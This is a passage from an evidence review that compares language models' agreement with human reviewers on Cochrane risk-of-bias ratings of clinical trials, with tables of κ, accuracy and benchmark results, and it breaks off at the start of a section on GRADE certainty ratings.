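| Randomisation process | 80%, 0.31 | 42%, −0.05 | 73%, 0.37 | 65%, 0.11 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 58%, 0.04 | 38%, −0.12 | 58%, 0.13 | 45%, −0.05 |
| Missing outcome data | 50%, −0.07 | 41%, −0.17 | 68%, 0.08 | 46%, −0.13 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 85%, −0.07 | 39%, −0.29 | 82%, −0.07 | 76%, −0.12 |
| Selection of the reported result | 74%, −0.13 | 43%, −0.21 | 92%, −0.03 | 62%, −0.13 |
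| Overall | 55%, 0.18 | 30%, −0.07 | 40%, 0.01 | 31%, −0.16 |

κ can be near zero despite high agreement, as in the measurement row, when one rating dominates. The two letters may also have calculated κ differently, since Descamps and colleagues didn't weight theirs and warn that this limits comparison with the original.

The replication was consistent with Kuitunen's main finding. No version of the test produced an overall κ above 0.18, and all three new versions had lower overall agreement than the original. But the replication made any single run harder to trust, because ChatGPT-4o's agreement fell by 9 to 46 percentage points, depending on the row, when a different team repeated the test. Descamps and colleagues also noticed that five articles appeared twice in the sample, because two meta-analyses had cited each of them. The human ratings were the same both times, but ChatGPT's differed.

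Descamps and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to intrinsic fluctuation in the model's responses, but this seems unlikely to be the main cause. Random fluctuation would change individual ratings in both directions and leave average agreement over 100 trials roughly unchanged. A drop in every row suggests a systematic difference, such as an update to the model or a change in how the articles were supplied. They describe the rerun model as both the same model and an updated version, so their letter can't show which of these explanations is right.

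The results in the letter also support the framework less strongly than Descamps and colleagues suggest. They write that it outperformed both earlier sets of results and cite its 73% agreement on randomisation and 82% on outcome measurement, but the original test had reached 80% and 85%. Averaged over all six rows, agreement was 68.8% for the framework and 67% for the original test. The framework did better on missing data and selective reporting and worse on the overall rating. The letter lists DeepDocs, the company that makes the framework, among its affiliations and declares no conflicts of interest.

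Descamps and colleagues make a sounder point that ordinary software could calculate the overall rating without a language model, because RoB 2 largely derives it from the domain ratings by rule. That would remove one source of error but would not change the domain ratings.

Kuitunen's result is also consistent with a later study that used a different reference standard. *ChatGPT-4o in Risk of Bias Assessments in Neonatology* (2025) compared the model's judgements with those in Cochrane reviews of newborn care, found insufficient agreement, and advised against promoting the model's use for risk of bias assessment.

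### GPT-4 on non-randomised studies

Hasan, Saadi and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, tested GPT-4 with ROBINS-I, Cochrane's tool for non-randomised studies. The model and the human reviewers gave the same overall rating to 61% of studies. Kendall's coefficient, which compares how two raters rank the studies, was 0.35. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report a Cohen's κ of 0.13 for the same ratings, so 61% raw agreement again coincided with little agreement beyond chance.

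Raw agreement was highest for the classification of interventions, which concerns whether a study correctly recorded who received which treatment. But Kendall's coefficient was highest for the selection of participants, missing data and the measurement of outcomes, where Hasan and colleagues describe agreement as moderate. One likely reason is that most studies classify treatments adequately, which raises raw agreement.

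Hasan and colleagues conclude that an independent human reviewer still has to work alongside the model. They also propose that review teams write a protocol before using a language model, specifying the task, model, prompt, human's role and measure of success. Their framework separates judgement from extraction, and a risk-of-bias rating requires both. GPT-4 would have to find what a study did about confounding, then decide how far the remaining differences between groups could have distorted the result.

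## Newer models tested in 2025 and 2026

Models from early 2025 still agreed poorly with published RoB 2 ratings. They included "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That approach should suit RoB 2, where one answer determines which question comes next. Most of these models were also too strict, whereas Claude 2 had been too lenient. Papers on this subject appear long after the testing, so several dated 2026 describe models from the first half of 2025.

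### Four models on 200 trials

Nyrhi and colleagues registered their methods in advance, tested four models between March and May 2025, and published their paper in March 2026. ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok 3 each rated 100 trials from recent Cochrane reviews with RoB 1, and 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals with RoB 2. The researchers adapted the Lanzhou team's prompt and supplied the full text of each trial, plus the protocol when they had it. A second researcher repeated the assessments from a new account to check whether each model's ratings were consistent.

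| Model | κ with humans, RoB 1 | κ with humans, RoB 2 | κ between its own runs, RoB 2 | Sensitivity, RoB 2 | Specificity, RoB 2 | High-risk ratings that humans shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 11 of 29 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 10 of 26 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1 of 2 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 4 of 13 |

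Sensitivity and specificity here are for identifying trials at high overall risk of bias. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with a sample of 20 high-risk trials and 80 others.

o3 and Gemini failed in opposite ways. o3 found 11 of the 20 high-risk trials but also flagged 18 of the other 80, so most of its high-risk ratings were false alarms. Gemini gave that rating only twice and missed 19 of the 20. Its specificity of 0.99 means little, since a program that never flagged anything would score 1.00. Yet Gemini had the highest κ of the four on RoB 2, and also the highest Gwet coefficient (0.45, compared with 0.17 for o3). Anyone who chose a model by its agreement score would have picked the one that almost never detects a high-risk trial.

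The models were better at detecting that a trial had some problem. Of the trials that humans rated above "low" risk, o3, DeepSeek and Grok also rated between 94% and 98% above "low". This was largely because they rated most trials above "low", including many that humans considered low risk, so their κ stayed near zero.

Agreement was clearly higher on RoB 1, but the two sets of κ aren't fully comparable. The RoB 1 values cover ratings across all seven domains, while the RoB 2 values cover only the overall rating, on which human appraisers also agree less. Nyrhi and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.92 for finding RoB 1 trials with at least one high-risk domain. All of these are below the 0.93 that flagging every trial would have given, since the published rates imply that 87 of the 100 trials had such a domain.

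The models' κ values on RoB 2 are lower than the 0.16 that Minozzi's four human raters reached, but the confidence intervals are too wide to establish a difference (o3's, for example, runs from −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings also came from only six meta-analyses, so a few teams' habits could strongly affect the result. The plan was to take the first ten trials from each meta-analysis, but the total exceeds 60, so some teams must have supplied more than ten.

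When the same model rated the same trials more than once with RoB 2, the κ between its runs was 0.34 to 0.52, so many ratings changed from run to run. Taking the most common rating from several runs could reduce that variation, but it wouldn't correct a model that is consistently too strict. DeepSeek v3, which isn't a reasoning model, did about as well as o3, so the study provides no evidence that longer reasoning helped.

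### The test with missing protocols

Reviewers need a trial's protocol to rate selection of the reported result. Nyrhi and colleagues told the models to look up protocols they hadn't been given, but none managed it, even when the protocol was public and the model had correctly identified the trial's registration number. The researchers used the chat interfaces in their basic mode, without extra features, which may partly explain the failures.

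To test how much the missing protocols mattered, the researchers replaced the model's rating for that domain with the human one whenever a trial's protocol was unavailable, then recalculated the overall rating. Agreement on the domain rose to a κ of 0.95 for o3 and 0.96 for DeepSeek. Agreement was bound to rise because the substituted ratings were the human ones, but the result shows that most disagreements in this domain arose where the protocol was missing.

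Replacing the ratings in this one domain barely improved the models' agreement with humans on the overall rating. o3's κ went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Even perfect ratings in this domain for the trials without protocols would have left agreement poor, because the models were also too strict in other domains. The test doesn't show how well the models would have used the protocols if they had received them. A protocol can also reveal planned analyses or the randomisation method when the trial report leaves them out, and replacing one domain's rating doesn't capture that benefit.

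### ChatGPT o3 against two human groups

Gandhi and colleagues tested o3 in April and May 2025 and published the results in July 2026. They drew one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses to avoid depending on a few teams. Three of the researchers also rated every trial with RoB 2 without seeing the published ratings, and settled their differences by discussion. They could therefore compare the model's disagreement with humans to the disagreement between two human groups on the same trials.

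| Overall RoB 2 rating | Same rating | Weighted κ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original review authors and panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| o3 and original review authors | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

Agreement between o3 and the panel on the overall rating was κ = 0.23. The κ of 0.33 reported in the abstract is the median of the values for the five domains and the overall rating.

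The model agreed less with either human group than the two groups agreed with each other. With 50 trials, the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain, but the human groups also differed substantially from each other. Agreement with o3 was 36% for the original authors and 46% for the panel, so a study's reported result would depend on which group's ratings it used as the reference.

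The original authors rated 28 trials as low risk of bias, 16 as some concerns and 6 as high risk. The panel's counts were 15, 24 and 11, and o3's were 12, 21 and 17. Much of the disagreement between o3 and the original authors comes from o3 being stricter, since with these counts they could have agreed on at most 34 of the 50 trials. The panel and o3 could have agreed on as many as 44 trials but agreed on only 23, so they mostly disagreed about which trials had problems, and making o3 more lenient wouldn't fix that.

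The original authors and o3 each identified five of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, a sensitivity of about 0.46. o3 also wrongly flagged 12 trials as high-risk, and the original authors wrongly flagged one, for specificities of 0.69 and 0.97. They had only three of the correctly identified trials in common, so together they would have found seven. This gives some support to using o3 as a second reader if someone has time to check the false alarms.

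o3 missed six high-risk trials. In three of them, the panel rated no single domain as high risk but found some concerns in three or four domains and raised the overall rating to high, as RoB 2 permits. o3 found concerns in only one or two domains in each of these trials. Its errors on the other three trials were clearer. In two of those, the panel rated the risk of bias from missing data as high and o3 rated it as low.

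The model followed the tool's rule for deriving the overall rating from the domain ratings in all 50 trials. The published human ratings broke this rule twice, once by calling a trial low risk overall despite a high-risk domain. An appraiser that correctly applied the rule to the human domain ratings would have been marked wrong on those two trials.

Agreement by domain is more favourable to o3 than the overall figures:

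| RoB 2 domain | κ, o3 and panel | κ, original authors and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 |

On the last three domains, o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the original authors did, but none of these differences is large enough to be reliable in 50 trials. On deviations from intended interventions, o3 agreed with the panel no more than expected by chance.

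Gandhi and colleagues suspect that their prompt made o3 strict. The panel looked up trial registrations, whereas the prompt restricted o3 to what the trial reported. The model could browse the web, but the researchers couldn't determine how often it did. Missing registration information can't fully explain the strictness, because o3's excess of high-risk ratings was larger for randomisation (nine trials, compared with the panel's three) than for selection of the reported result (three, compared with one).

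### o3-mini on 29 trials

A separate team in Taiwan reported higher scores. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews. The study ran between December 2024 and February 2025 but was not published until September 2026. The model matched Cochrane's overall rating for 79.3% of trials in its first run and 86.2% in its second.

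These figures come from an easier test, because the researchers merged "some concerns" and "high" into one class. On that basis, o3 in Nyrhi's study would also have looked sensitive, since it flagged 96% of the trials above "low". Across both runs, nine of o3-mini's ten errors on the overall rating were false alarms, so it was strict in the same way as o3. The merged rating does not show whether o3-mini confused moderate and serious problems.

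The results for the domain ratings are less favourable. Cells with two figures show the first run, then the second. The κ values and the column for a constant answer were calculated from the published counts.

| RoB 2 domain | Accuracy | Accuracy if every trial were "low" | Problem trials flagged | κ with Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 62.1%, 62.1% | 75.9% | 5, 5 of 7 | 0.23, 0.23 |
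| Deviations from intended interventions | 69.0%, 82.8% | 75.9% | 3, 3 of 7 | 0.19, 0.45 |
| Missing outcome data | 79.3%, 75.9% | 82.8% | 4, 2 of 5 | 0.45, 0.22 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 86.2%, 89.7% | 86.2% | 2, 2 of 4 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| Selection of the reported result | 69.0%, 69.0% | 72.4% | 5, 5 of 8 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Average accuracy was 73.1% in the first run and 75.9% in the second, whereas rating every domain low risk would have scored 78.6%. The positive κ values show that o3-mini detected some real differences between trials, but with only four to eight problem trials per domain, changing one or two ratings can double or halve κ.

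The two runs agreed on 89% of domain ratings, and agreement was highest on randomisation (κ = 0.86). The model was least accurate in that domain, so it was mostly repeating the same mistakes. The study used Cochrane's ratings as the reference standard and had no second human group to compare with the model, so it can't support Lai, Lin and Liu's conclusion that the model's accuracy was "largely comparable" to that of Cochrane's authors.

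One of those reference ratings contained a misprint. Correcting it lowered the model's accuracy on deviations in the second run from 82.8% to 79.3%, because the model's rating had happened to match the misprint.

### Models released since August 2025

Two studies from September 2026 cover later models. The broader one, *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a Beijing team unconnected with the Lanzhou study of RoB 2. Its benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, includes 626 RoB 2 assessments of results from 201 trials, with ratings from Cochrane reviews and other published work. Each model answered the signalling questions and also rated the domains directly. The researchers then ran the signalling answers through RoB 2's algorithm, as the Lanzhou team had done with Claude.

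The table shows five of the newer models. The first two columns give accuracy against the published domain ratings. The last column gives the share of assessments in which the model's entire output, from the first answer to the overall rating, followed the tool's rules.

| Model | Direct domain ratings | Its answers with the algorithm | Fully consistent with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% | 23.8% |
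| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 51.5% | 18.9% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues call the low figures in the last column catastrophic, but those figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct rating followed from its own answers in 88% of domains. At that rate, all five domains would be consistent only about half the time. Calculating the ratings from the answers removes the inconsistency, but it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by only three percentage points, so most of the model's disagreement with human reviewers came from its answers.

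These accuracies are not obviously better than those of much older models such as Claude 2, which averaged about 65% across the same five domains in 2024. The comparison doesn't show whether models have improved, because the two samples may differ in difficulty and in how common each rating is, and the later study reports no κ against the human ratings. The published ratings may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would raise their scores.

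The models differed most on selection of the reported result, where direct accuracy was 68.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.8% for GPT 5.1. They received the same trial reports and prompts. They may have made different assumptions about plans that the reports didn't describe, but the study doesn't test whether this explains the difference.

The benchmark also checks whether a correct rating rests on the right text, using a separate set of RoB 1 ratings for which human reviewers had quoted their evidence. The researchers counted a correct rating as a "blind guess" if the model's quotation overlapped less than 80% with the reviewer's. By this definition, 46% of all Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were blind guesses, but the figure falls to 3% if an overlap of 10% is enough. The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that quotes a different but equally relevant sentence isn't guessing.

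Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 on 97 trials. The trials all came from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes run by community and primary care workers. Exact agreement with Cochrane ranged from 42% to 71% across models and domains, and from 90% to 98% when the researchers reduced the ratings to two classes. GPT-5 did best, with two-class overall ratings that all matched Cochrane's and a highest weighted κ of 0.81.

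That is the highest κ for any general model on RoB 2 in these studies, but it is a weighted figure and the top of a range rather than an average. A perfect two-class score is also easy to get if nearly every trial in the review had problems, which is plausible for programmes whose participants know what they are receiving and report their own symptoms. The result comes from one review team, so a test on trials from many reviews could give quite different results.

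Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5 check whether passages from the trial reports supported each model's explanations. The passages supported 64.3% of GPT-5's own claims, and the rates for all three models fell between 60% and 65%. The small difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 suggests that the check wasn't very sensitive to the quality of the explanations. It used only five retrieved passages per question, so it could miss support elsewhere in a report. Also, when a model correctly says that a report omits a detail, there may be no passage that supports the claim.

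These models have since been replaced, and no published study seems to have tested the leading systems of autumn 2026 on this task.

### Systems with several steps

No published study seems to have evaluated a system that looks up a trial's protocol and registration before rating it, which would address one clear weakness of the chat models. The multi-step systems that researchers have tested use only the text that a user supplies.

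*ROBoto2* searches an uploaded trial report for relevant paragraphs, has a language model answer each signalling question, and calculates the ratings with RoB 2's algorithm. On 245 trials that experts had rated by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of four older models, with an F1 on the signalling questions of 0.71 when it received the whole paper and 0.65 when it received only the three most relevant paragraphs. The models often chose high-risk answers or "no information" even when the report contained the evidence, so missing protocols don't fully explain these answers.

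*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRoB-1, a system that uses a small open model, Gemma 2-9B, fine-tuned on 4,321 published RoB 1 ratings. A person selects the relevant passage, and the model proposes a rating with a quotation. The researchers left out selective reporting because judging it requires protocols and registrations. On 161 ratings from 24 new trials, the model was right 73% to 74% of the time, with a κ of about 0.46. Accuracy was 52% to 60% without fine-tuning, and always answering "low" would have scored 68%.

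Two clinicians who checked TRoB-1's output raised its accuracy to 82.0% and 84.5%, and neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one. They took 455 and 488 minutes, about half as long as each reviewer working without the model took on the same trials. They spent most of that time finding passages, which a fully automatic system would have to do by itself.

Some review teams have already used models that none of these studies tested. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot for its first RoB 2 ratings, then had Opus 4.5 reconcile them before human review. The team didn't calculate how well the four systems agreed. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition* used Claude models up to Opus 4.6 in a similar way, but two members of the team rated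 the studies before they saw the models' output. This keeps the human ratings independent, so the team can compare them with the models' ratings.

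## Why the results diverge, and which steps of an appraisal fail

In autumn 2023, Claude matched human experts on 89.5% of ratings in the Lanzhou test. A few months later, Claude 2 matched Cochrane's overall rating for 41% of trials, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, had a κ of 0.06 on RoB 2. Agreement did not rise with newer models, so most of the spread probably comes from how researchers designed the tests.

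### What the tests did differently

Two studies each compared one set of model ratings with both published ratings and ratings by the researchers' own reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the Lanzhou test by Huang and colleagues, and o3, in the test by Gandhi and colleagues, both scored nine or ten points higher against the researchers' own reviewers. In-house reviewers often work from the same documents as the model and help write its instructions. They may also be more careful than people rating studies for a large review, in which case the higher score is the fairer one.

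Results also depend on the appraisal tool. The Lanzhou team's best scores came from a form that had no middle category and on which half the items concerned blinding. Those scores were also averages over items, which are nearly always higher than agreement on the overall rating. Claude 2, for example, agreed with Cochrane on about 65% of domain ratings but only 41% of overall ratings.

Merging two rating categories greatly increases agreement on overall ratings. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues scored Claude 2 on three categories. Combining "some concerns" and "high" in their published counts raises agreement from 41% to 61%, although Claude's ratings are the same. κ rises much less, from 0.04 to 0.17. For missing outcome data, where few trials were at high risk, agreement rises by only six percentage points.

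The choice of statistic can also change how well a model appears to agree with reviewers. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate 128 observational studies of a group of industrial chemicals. The model's rating was identical to the reviewers' final rating 64.5% of the time. For the same ratings, κ was 0.20, F1 was 0.31, and a version of Gwet's coefficient that gives credit for near misses was 0.88. On the usual scale, agreement was slight by κ and almost perfect by Gwet's coefficient. Adam and colleagues report that the models often answered "probably low" where humans had answered "low", a near miss that lowers Gwet's coefficient only slightly.

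Access to protocols explains less of the divergence than one might expect. The Lanzhou models of 2023 had no protocols because the option of linking them to outside sources was still in beta testing, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. This didn't lower their scores, because the experts had also worked without protocols. The 2023 test of GPT-4 supplied protocols or registrations when they existed, yet weighted κ was no higher than 0.17. Where a protocol was missing, Nyrhi and colleagues replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the human one, and overall agreement hardly changed.

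The effect of prompt development is harder to assess because no study seems to have tested it separately. The Lanzhou prompt contained the experts' own rules on missing data and vague reporting, which probably raised agreement. Prompt changes that don't add a team's rules seem to have little effect. Extensive instructions barely helped GPT-4, and worked examples in the prompt did not change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores in *ROBoto2*.

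These differences could account for the gap. Claude 2's domain average was about 65%. Merging two categories might add a few points and using an in-house standard about ten, bringing it to nearly 80%. The simpler tool and the tailored prompt could plausibly add the other ten points or so. This is only a rough estimate, since the effects may overlap, but it suggests that the gap could arise even if the Lanzhou models were no better at judging trials.

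### Pooled estimates

No published meta-analysis seems to have pooled language models' accuracy on risk of bias. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) examined how researchers report tests of these models on review tasks. It found that researchers often described the models as performing well and nearly ready for practical use, though usually in cautious terms. It calls for clearer reporting standards.

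A pooled average would mostly reflect which study designs it included. In tests of general models against published reviews, κ for the overall RoB 2 rating has mostly been between −0.2 and 0.25. Much higher values, 0.51 for ChatGPT-4o and up to 0.81 for GPT-5, come from studies that took most or all of their trials from a single Cochrane review. One team probably applies its rules more consistently than dozens of teams do, which would make its ratings easier to match. A useful meta-analysis would need each study's full table of model ratings against human ratings, so that analysts could calculate the same statistics for every study.

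### Finding the evidence

A model's appraisal can differ from a human reviewer's because the model gets a fact wrong, draws the wrong rating from the right facts, or applies a stricter standard than the reviewer did for rating a trial low risk. The final rating doesn't show which of these happened. Three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with human answers, test some of the steps that lead to the rating.

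Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*, built the RoBBR benchmark from 700 papers that reviewers had rated in 58 Cochrane reviews and 496 other reviews. In its main task, which has 3,395 test questions, the model rates one paper on one source of bias, using a three-level scale. Two smaller tasks use the explanations that Cochrane reviewers wrote for their ratings. In the retrieval task (313 questions), the model finds the sentences in the paper that the explanation is based on. In the selection task (465 questions), it picks the reviewer's explanation from seven candidates.

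To prepare the retrieval task, GPT-4 split each explanation into separate points and checked every sentence in the paper against each point. On a sample of 13,575 sentence-point pairs, it agreed with human annotators about as well (κ = 0.71) as two human teams agreed with each other (κ = 0.73). A model's score is the share of points covered by the sentences it selects. It may select only as many sentences as are needed to cover every point.

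Each cell in the table gives GPT-4o's score and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, in per cent. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the rating categories, so a model can't score well by giving every paper the same rating.

| Type of bias | Points covered by chosen sentences | Right explanation selected | Macro-F1 on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (randomisation and concealment) | 60.5, 55.4 | 58.5, 73.1 | 50.5, 52.8 |
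| Performance (blinding of participants and staff) | 41.5, 37.0 | 48.3, 50.6 | 54.7, 50.6 |
| Detection (blinding of assessors) | 50.1, 37.2 | 42.7, 51.2 | 43.7, 43.3 |
| Attrition (missing data) | 42.4, 30.7 | 60.2, 73.5 | 36.5, 37.1 |
| Selective reporting | 43.0, 35.5 | 26.3, 51.3 | 34.4, 33.6 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | not tested | not tested | 32.7, 34.2 |
| Average | 47.5, 39.2 | 47.2, 59.9 | 42.1, 41.9 |

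GPT-4o was better at finding evidence and Claude was better at recognising the right explanation, but their ratings were equally good. For missing data, both models selected the reviewer's explanation fairly often but gave poor ratings, which suggests that recognising why a reviewer worried about dropouts is easier than deciding how many dropouts are too many.

RoBBR also compares the language models with RobotReviewer, using two rating categories, on the four items that the older program could rate. Stock phrases often indicate the answer on these items. Macro-F1 was 56.7% for RobotReviewer, 65.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Claude, each with a margin of error of about eight points. With only 99 questions, the test can't establish that the language models were better on these items.

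*ROBoto2* tests models on individual signalling questions. Its dataset covers 521 reports of trials in children, with 8,954 answered questions. The scores below use only the 245 reports that experts rated by hand. For the other 276, two experts started from a model's suggested answers. The table gives F1 by domain. Three of the models read the whole paper, but GPT-3.5 couldn't take in that much text, so it got three retrieved paragraphs.

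| RoB 2 domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

These scores look good beside those for overall ratings in other studies, partly because some questions nearly always have the same answer. Small error rates also add up over the questions in a trial. Claude's domain scores average 0.82, while the paper's overall figure, which must have been calculated differently, is 0.71. The experts answered about 18 questions per trial, so at those rates Claude would get about three to five wrong. A single wrong answer can change a domain rating and then the overall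 one.

Better retrieval clearly reduces errors of fact. Claude's average domain score was 0.73 with one retrieved paragraph, 0.78 with three and 0.82 with the whole paper. The search tool was weak, and the paragraph that the human expert had marked was among its top three results only 45.5% of the time. But a model that already has the whole paper can't gain much from a better search of it, because the material it lacks, such as the protocol, is outside the paper.

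Even with the whole text available, the stronger models often overlooked relevant information. When Claude answered "no information", the experts had given the same answer only about 42% of the time, and for GPT-4o the figure was 37% (both calculated from published averages over several test settings). *ROBoto2* suggests that safety training may have made these models too cautious, but the study didn't test this.

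A model can also get the rating right while citing the wrong passage. LogiMed-RoB, a September 2026 benchmark by Huang, Tang and colleagues, tests for this on 1,048 RoB 1 ratings from 659 trials. Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of ratings counted as "blind guesses" at the 80% cut-off for overlap with the reviewer's quotation. One of the benchmark's own examples, on missing data in a trial of doxycycline for a blistering skin disease, doesn't support that label. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the sentences on how the trialists filled in missing data and whom they analysed, while the reviewer's recorded sentence was about how many patients the trialists had decided to recruit. The model's evidence scored zero, although it looks more relevant than the reviewer's.

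### From the facts to a rating

Models do only slightly better when researchers hand them the right passages, which suggests that finding evidence is not their main difficulty. On RoBBR, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 40.3% using only sentences it had found itself and 46.1% using the correct ones, each give or take about seven points. Wang and colleagues then told another model, o4-mini, the correct rating for each paper and had it highlight supporting sentences. Even with these highlights, which could hint at the answer, GPT-4o improved only from 42.5% to 44.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 40.3% to 44.5%.

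Other studies support this. When GPT-5-mini received the passages that human reviewers had identified, it matched their final rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for individual humans. The humans' own ratings probably contributed to the final one, which would raise their agreement with it. On LogiMed-RoB, one model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4% when it saw only the sentences that reviewers had quoted.

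The results diverge partly because a quoted sentence loses its context and because many ratings depend on what a report leaves out. When given only the quoted sentences, the LogiMed-RoB model did worse on low-risk ratings (63% correct, down from 68%) and better on the middle category (54%, up from 47%). It seems to have become more cautious when given less of the trial report.

LogiMed-RoB also checks whether models follow RoB 2's fixed rules, using 626 assessments with 22 signalling questions each. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed these rules.

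| Model | Skips or answers follow-up questions as required | Domain rating follows from its answers | The same, for deviations only | Overall rating follows from its domain ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 48.2 | 96.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 55.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 87.6 | 58.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Baichuan M3 (a medical model) | 94.0 | 72.6 | 35.3 | 99.3 |
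| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 60.1 | 22.7 | 100 |

In the table, the models apply the simple rule for the overall rating almost perfectly and have the most trouble with the domain ratings, especially for deviations from intended interventions. The table doesn't show whether the answers are true.

The scores for deviations may be too low, however, because one published example appears to be marked incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew the treatment, that the trial itself had caused no deviations from it, and that the analysis was appropriate, then rated the domain low risk. Huang, Tang and colleagues count this as an error because they say those answers should give "some concerns", but Cochrane's published flowchart appears to give "low". If they applied the same rule throughout the benchmark, they marked some correct ratings as inconsistent.

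Another example counts an overall rating of "high" as an error because Gemini had rated no domain "high". But Gemini had rated four of the five domains "some concerns", and RoB 2 allows reviewers to raise the overall rating to "high" in such a case.

The benchmark's claim that models often reach the right rating through wrong answers is also doubtful. The benchmark reports 805 domains in which only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's two ratings (the direct one and the one derived from its answers) was correct. The two ratings must differ in all 805, but the consistency score in the table implies that they differed in only about 343 of 2,769 domains.

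Deriving the domain ratings from the models' answers with ordinary code raised agreement with expert ratings by no more than five points for the commercial models. For Qwen3 32B, a small open model, agreement rose from 34.9% to 58.4%. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 46.4% to 66.6%, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when code calculated its ratings too. Much of the apparent difference between weak and strong models therefore came from how well they followed the flowchart that turns answers into ratings, which code can do without error. Code can't remove disagreements that come from the answers themselves or from experts departing from the flowchart.

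Code can sometimes help turn the facts a model extracts into answers. Lai and colleagues counted 30 errors in which a model correctly identified that a report gave no details of its random sequence but did not apply the prompt's rule for such cases. If the model had recorded only "method not stated", a program could have applied the rule and prevented all 30 errors. The same approach works for any cut-off on missing data, but not for questions such as whether patients' expectations influenced their pain scores, because nobody can write a general rule for that.

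### A stricter threshold

Some disagreements remain even when both sides accept the same facts. Two of the *ROBoto2* experts independently answered 440 questions about 20 trials, and their agreement was κ = 0.40. One leaned towards "some concerns" or "high", while the other more often chose "low" when the trial report seemed to say enough. After meeting to revisit Cochrane's guidance, they agreed on every question.

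Recent models mostly rate trials as a stricter expert would. In the 276 reports that experts rated with software support, the software alone would have rated 101 trials at high risk of bias. The experts rated 47 that way, even though they had seen the software's answers first. Frequent "no information" answers can't easily explain the difference, because the software used GPT-3.5 at the time, which almost never gave that answer in the benchmark.

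How much this strictness matters depends on which human judgments the model is compared with. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, correcting it could have brought o3 much closer to the original review authors but only slightly closer to the researchers' panel.

Better retrieval can't remove a difference in threshold, because the two raters already agree on the facts. Code can shift the threshold, for example by treating "probably yes" differently, but someone first has to decide where it should be. Written rules for a particular review address the difference more directly. They raised agreement among human raters in the cannabis review, and they probably contributed to the high scores in Lanzhou. No study seems to have tested whether a threshold fitted to one team's ratings also works for another's.

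## Automating GRADE ratings of certainty

Rating the certainty of evidence takes much more than judging each trial. An assessor has to group the trials by comparison and outcome, pool their results, decide how large an effect would matter to patients, and judge GRADE's five reasons for rating down across the whole group. Errors in the trial ratings carry over into these steps, which can also introduce new ones. Researchers have tested a few programs on the task, but they have tested general language models on full GRADE ratings much less often than on risk of bias.

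### Which reasons a program can compute

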